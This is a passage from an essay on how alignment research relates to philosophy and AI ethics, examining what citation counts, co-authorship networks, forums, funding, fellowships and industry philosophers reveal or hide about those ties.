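Papers with the same label can have different purposes. Ethics researchers often want explanations so that people can challenge a decision after a system has failed them, whereas safety researchers want to find the fault before the system fails. The authors point out this difference but still count both kinds of work as overlap. They also set out to argue that the fields should work on common problems, and no second person checked their labels.

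About 5% of the safety papers were labeled as normative work on value alignment and corrigibility, and about 4% as decision theory, the study of rational choice. Among the ethics papers, 4% were labeled as work on value conflicts and 3% as metaethics, which studies the nature of moral claims, such as whether they can be true. By this rough comparison, safety researchers take up questions of interest to philosophers about as often as AI ethics researchers do. This fits the earlier observation that most AI ethics research is not philosophy.

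The safety figures are several times higher than those in the conference study, where the subdomains closest to philosophy made up 1.6% of safety papers. One reason is that the conference study allowed only one subdomain per paper. The choice of sources probably matters too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched no philosophy journals, but they included publications from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and from two Oxford institutes where many philosophers worked, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute. Some philosophers' work on AI therefore entered the safety half.

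Other choices pushed the figures down. The authors excluded blog posts, which removed much of the theoretical writing on the Alignment Forum. They also seem to have included ordinary machine learning papers from large companies' publication lists. The labelled papers they picked at random as illustrations include "Consistency Models", on faster image generation, and "Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning". Their rules excluded papers that were not about safety, but neither title suggests a safety paper. If there are many like these, the safety half will look closer to mainstream machine learning, and further from philosophy, than safety research is.

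The study therefore indicates how often philosophical topics appear in formal safety papers, but not how much philosophy has influenced them. An abstract about decision theory would get the same label whether a philosopher, an economist or a computer scientist wrote it. To learn whether safety researchers treat these topics as philosophers do, someone would have to code articles from philosophy journals with the same labels and then compare the full arguments.

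### Using philosophy and citing it

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues, proposes training systems on people's feedback. In a passage that Smart and colleagues quote, it claims that this approach is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided people give enough feedback. A utilitarian might accept this, because people can rate the effects of what a system does. A deontologist who cares about the intention behind an action has reason to object, because two systems can behave identically for different reasons and receive the same feedback. Whether feedback can capture every ethical theory is therefore a question in moral philosophy. The paper answers it in a sentence that cites nobody, so a count of citations to philosophers would miss this answer.

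Nick Bostrom's work is probably an example of the reverse. McKinlay and colleagues found that about a quarter of their 172 papers cite him. They mention this when describing why researchers consider alignment important, and superintelligence is a frequent worry among those reasons. Most of the evaluations they reviewed were theoretical proofs or simulations, often of simple tasks. In one simulation, an agent learns to put a bag of rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it in another agent's path. Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence can motivate such an experiment, but they don't affect how it works or what would count as success.

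McKinlay and colleagues did not check how many of the 43 papers use his arguments after the introduction, so the extent of this kind of citation is unknown. A coder could find out by judging whether each paper's method or conclusions would change without the reference. The coder could also mark every claim that depends on a disputed philosophical position, with or without a citation. Comparing the two sets of results would show whether citation counts overstate or understate philosophy's part in alignment research, and by how much.

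## Ties that publication records do not capture

Before a researcher publishes on alignment, someone has usually persuaded her that the subject matters, taught her its methods and found money for her work. These ties seldom lead to a citation or a shared paper. Social scientists and journalists have looked for them through interviews and by following the field's forums, grants and careers. Most of their evidence concerns the AI safety community, which is wider than alignment, and little of it is numerical. It can still suggest whether counts of citations and shared papers are likely to overstate or understate the field's ties.

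### How the community recruits and funds itself

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues in *First Monday* in 2024, treats AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It draws on a qualitative analysis of four "sites". Ahmed had earlier worked on the study at Princeton University, whose technology policy centre, CITP, listed the sites when it announced a talk by her: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community sustains itself because its ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

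Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. She decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models at a company and reads forum posts about safety in her spare time. Publication data would record none of this. If she later wrote a paper, a co-authorship network would link her to colleagues at the company but not to the people who drew her into the field. Of the four sites, only research papers regularly enter such data, so the counts probably understate how much community members rely on each other.

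However, the study can't show that AI safety is more closed than other specialties, because Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth and left others aside. Many scientific fields have their own summer schools, prizes and mailing lists. The special issue that carried the paper is also an example of a small group supporting its own work. Its editors told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they had gathered critical papers that were proving hard to publish, and that the contributors reviewed each other's work.

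Another interview study, *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025), found more disagreement within the community. It examined effective altruism, the movement that funds much of AI safety. The part on AI draws on 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism, and 15 later ones about AI safety. The study found that effective altruists try to redirect research and redraw the boundaries of expert communities, as Ahmed's account would predict. But it also found two conflicting ideals of philanthropy, one decentralised and based on hope for radical breakthroughs, the other technocratic and based on an expectation of steady progress, so people who share forums and funders may still disagree about what research is for.

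The same study describes a tie to philosophy that citation counts would miss. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill led the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. Philosophers therefore helped build a movement that pays for alignment research, including experiments by researchers who may never cite a philosopher. This shows that philosophers influenced which problems received money, but not that they influenced how researchers tried to solve them.

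Funding records can also overstate ties. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors took money from the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, to get a term off from teaching. They saw it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. A study that searches acknowledgements for funders, as the conference study did, would link these professors to the safety community on weak grounds.

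Ahmed also said that she and her colleagues had seen forum users suggest leaving out or playing down a project's connection to effective altruism. Anyone who followed that advice would look like an outsider. Nobody has measured which error is more common, so it is unclear whether these errors make the conference study's figure (16% of safety papers with a link in 2026) too high or too low.

### What researchers gained and lost outside universities

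Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* attributes the AI safety community's separateness partly to how academics treated it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the publication that until recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Researchers who expected powerful AI within years also found universities slow and short of computing power. They set up their own training programmes, funders and places to publish.

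The main advantage of working outside formal publication was speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay he compared to three years in other fields. Forums offered detailed discussion within days. People who already know each other can also share results with a message and hire without a long search. Non-profits gave researchers some of the freedom of a university without a company's commercial pressures.

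The essay argues that, in exchange, the field lost outside scrutiny and some of the public trust that academic scientists enjoy. Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends, colleagues or partners at the organisations they deal with professionally. These ties make it easier for a few ideas to dominate, and they appear in a co-authorship network only if the people involved also publish together.

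A missing citation may sometimes be accurate evidence that one paper did not influence another. According to the essay, researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, often ignore mainstream venues and rediscover existing methods. If a newcomer reinvents a method without having read the earlier paper, that paper had no influence on the newcomer's work, and a citation count correctly shows none. A comparison of texts would find the two papers similar and could wrongly suggest a connection.

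Companies' control over publication hides other work. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts, mostly for their effect on the company's image. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. This is one person's account of one company, but it offers another explanation for the finding that AI companies have many papers and few well-connected partners. Some of their joint work with outsiders may never have been published.

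The essay relies on interviews and examples, not on a measure of insularity, and several readers of Transformer disputed it. One thought most of the criticism was a few years out of date, because training organisations now recruit well beyond effective altruism, for instance through LinkedIn advertisements. The same reader doubted that a fair comparison would show academia to be less insular. Another pointed to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had held a conference for academics and offered £15 million in grants, enough for only half the projects it wanted to support. This reader also said that most fellows of MATS, the mentoring programme, publish at a main conference, and that those who don't work on subjects academics find uninteresting.

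The readers gave no data for these claims, but the conference study supports some of them. MATS was the primary organisation on more of the study's safety papers than any other group on the list, and most of the 2026 papers had no link to any listed group. The essay quotes Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, as saying that safety has become very popular among computer science students. The older picture of a small, self-contained community therefore fits people who entered the field before ChatGPT better than those who wrote recent conference papers. It may still describe the people who allocate money and set priorities. Transformer has a stake in that question, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

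### Why forum posts drop out of citation data

A citation index needs a record of each work and a list of the works it cites. For a journal article, the publisher usually registers a DOI with the title and authors, and often submits the reference list, which the index matches against its other records. A forum post normally has a web address but no DOI. Its author may use a pseudonym, and its sources are links in the text rather than a reference list. When a conference paper cites the post, the index may have no record to match with the reference.

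A single post missing from a citation index can hide a link between two fields. Suppose a philosopher's article prompts a forum post that cites it, and the post prompts a machine learning paper that cites only the post. An index without the post would show no path from philosophy to machine learning.

Missing posts can also make alignment look more like mainstream machine learning, because the index drops an alignment paper's references to forum posts but keeps its references to machine learning papers. Collecting references directly from the papers would avoid this error but would still miss everything the posts link to.

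These gaps exist partly because the Alignment Forum's founders chose a website over a journal. They wrote that they wanted to coordinate researchers from many organisations with very different approaches, and thought a forum was a more promising way to develop shared standards (quoted in an encyclopedia entry by Pablo, 2022).

In a 2023 post that Transformer summarises, Krueger reported other reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing at machine learning venues. They typically say they already work with everyone they want to talk to, don't know how to write machine learning papers, or are too busy. Researchers who already talk to each other every day have less need to publish, so publication records may underrepresent some of the strongest ties.

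Part of the loss is temporary, because some researchers post a result on LessWrong first and turn it into a paper later. The index then records the idea, but with the paper's later date, which could make it look as though conference researchers had reached it first.

Adding the forum's posts to the data would correct some of these errors but introduce another. To join the Alignment Forum, applicants must first earn the trust of existing members, for example by writing good posts on LessWrong; working on alignment professionally is not enough. Forum data would therefore miss machine learning researchers who study alignment but take no part in these sites. Such data, including the 2022 collection of posts, will tend to make alignment look more separate from machine learning than it is.

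### A journal for work without reviewers

Riedel and MacKinlay's planned journal would give some of this research a formal record. *An Alignment Journal* promises DOIs for articles and standard identifiers for authors, so that citation indexes can find both.

The founders see a different gap in each existing venue. Editors of traditional journals often don't know the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences rely on a limited pool of hurried reviewers and often have no place for research beyond conventional computer science. Workshops usually provide no formal publication. On forums, expert readers examine the most popular posts closely and may ignore the rest. A paper that combines moral philosophy with learning theory could fail at all of them because no reviewer there understands both fields.

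The founders plan to find reviewers by announcing submissions publicly and letting researchers nominate themselves or others, including people from neighbouring disciplines. They expect to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. They tried smaller payments for the proceedings of a 2025 conference, offering about $850 per paper for a summary and an average of two and a half reviews. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers responded more slowly after the conference, so payment alone may not keep experts engaged.

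Publication records also rarely show who reviewed a paper. A philosopher might spend days correcting an argument in an alignment paper without being named in it. The journal intends to publish the names of reviewers of accepted papers by default, which would make it possible to count how often philosophers and mainstream machine learning researchers review alignment work, and how often the same few insiders review each other's papers.

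The Alignment Journal has begun inviting selected authors to submit papers, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. It wants theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments that would still matter if any particular model or benchmark disappeared. It welcomes experiments that test such claims, but will normally reject benchmark papers and new training techniques whose main merit is better performance.

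The journal welcomes work in moral philosophy, including metaethics, as well as decision theory, information theory and statistical physics. It also accepts preprints from PhilPapers, an archive for philosophers. It is uncertain how much philosophy the journal will publish, because the topics it chooses depend on its editors' expertise, and the senior editors it has introduced come mostly from mathematics, statistics and computer science. It is currently unlikely to review work on the societal impacts, ethics and governance of AI.

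If the journal succeeds, theoretical alignment papers will become more visible in databases like ETO's. Anyone who repeats the earlier studies would then need to check whether a rise in theory or in citations to philosophy comes from new research or from the new journal. The journal's scope could also make alignment look further from AI ethics, because papers on ethics and governance would have to appear elsewhere.

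### Fellows, mentors and people with two employers

Fellowships separate where someone works from the affiliation listed on the paper. The fellow may still be enrolled at a university, while the mentor, who often shapes the question and the method, may work at a company or non-profit. Applications to the MATS fellowship have grown about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

Publication records can represent the same supervision in three ways, depending on which affiliation a student lists and whether her mentor is a co-author. Suppose a doctoral student on a non-profit's fellowship spends three months on a project supervised by a researcher at an AI company. If both are authors and she lists her university, a network of institutions links the university to the company. If she lists the fellowship instead, the network links the non-profit to the company. If she lists her university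 and only thanks her mentor, the paper appears to be university research.

The direction of the error therefore depends on what a study measures. Counting only affiliations makes universities look more important and companies more isolated than they are, a problem the two students acknowledged in their network of 200 papers. Searching acknowledgements finds some of the missing mentors, but it can also count a short conversation the same as months of supervision. The fellowships' own records of who supervised whom would be a better source. An analyst could match them with published papers to see how often the author line leaves out the mentor or the mentor's employer.

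Some senior researchers, too, work at both a university and a company. Jacob Tsimerman, an adviser to the Alignment Journal, is a mathematics professor at the University of Toronto and a safety researcher at OpenAI. Benjamin Van Roy, a senior editor at the journal, is a professor at Stanford and leads a team at Google DeepMind. A database that records only one affiliation per author loses this direct tie between a university and a company, but recording both can make a paper that either man writes alone look like a collaboration between two institutions.

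A person's employer is also weak evidence of what they believe. Émile Torres, a critic of the ideas behind much of AI safety, told Hendrix about contacts at DeepMind who work on narrow technical problems and reject the wider outlook of the company's founders. Labelling their employer a "safety organisation" or an "AI company" doesn't distinguish them from colleagues who joined because of that outlook.

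### Philosophers inside AI companies

The best-known philosophers in the industry include Amanda Askell at Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel and Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*, a survey of press coverage, describes them as "embedded" in the companies. All three would appear in the networks of institutions as company researchers, which obscures their ties to philosophy. Gabriel's ties are easier to see than some, since alignment researchers can cite his journal articles.

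Much of what such philosophers contribute may appear in documents that citation indexes don't cover. Anthropic, for example, has published a "constitution" that sets out how its Claude models should behave. The Week reports that the document's sources include Immanuel Kant, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. A rule about when a model may withhold the truth could affect millions of conversations without adding one citation to a philosophy journal. Citation counts therefore probably understate philosophy's influence on how companies decide their AI systems should behave.

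It is hard to say how much publication records understate philosophy's ties to AI alignment, because a company can hire philosophers without following their advice. Critics quoted in the press suspect "ethics-washing", in which a company employs philosophers to look responsible and to suggest that its products are advanced enough to need them. They also point out that staff philosophers ultimately answer to investors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has claimed that the company consulted "hundreds of moral philosophers" about ChatGPT's rules, but the number alone doesn't show what they recommended or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

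A resemblance between a company's methods and a philosophical idea is also weak evidence of a tie. The Week connects efforts to stop chatbots from flattering users with Socrates' view that wisdom includes knowing what one doesn't know, but engineers could just as well have started on the problem because users complained.

Successive drafts of a model's guidelines would be better evidence, because researchers could check whether a philosopher's objection changed a rule. They could then test the model before and after the change to see whether the new rule changed its behaviour. Without access to drafts, researchers could start with job advertisements, which *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* already uses to study how organisations describe the people they want for safety work. Counting the advertisements that list training in philosophy as a qualification, and reading the listed duties, would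 help distinguish jobs that shape models from jobs that mainly involve public communication.

Interviews could trace influence more directly if they asked about it. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked people in the field which research would most reduce the risk of catastrophe and what mistakes the community had made. Participants were asked to answer from their own understanding and not defer to other people's opinions. This instruction is sensible for collecting independent judgements, but it discourages people from naming those who influenced them. A study of alignment's ties would ask participants to describe a recent change in their research and say whose argument, paper or conversation led to it.
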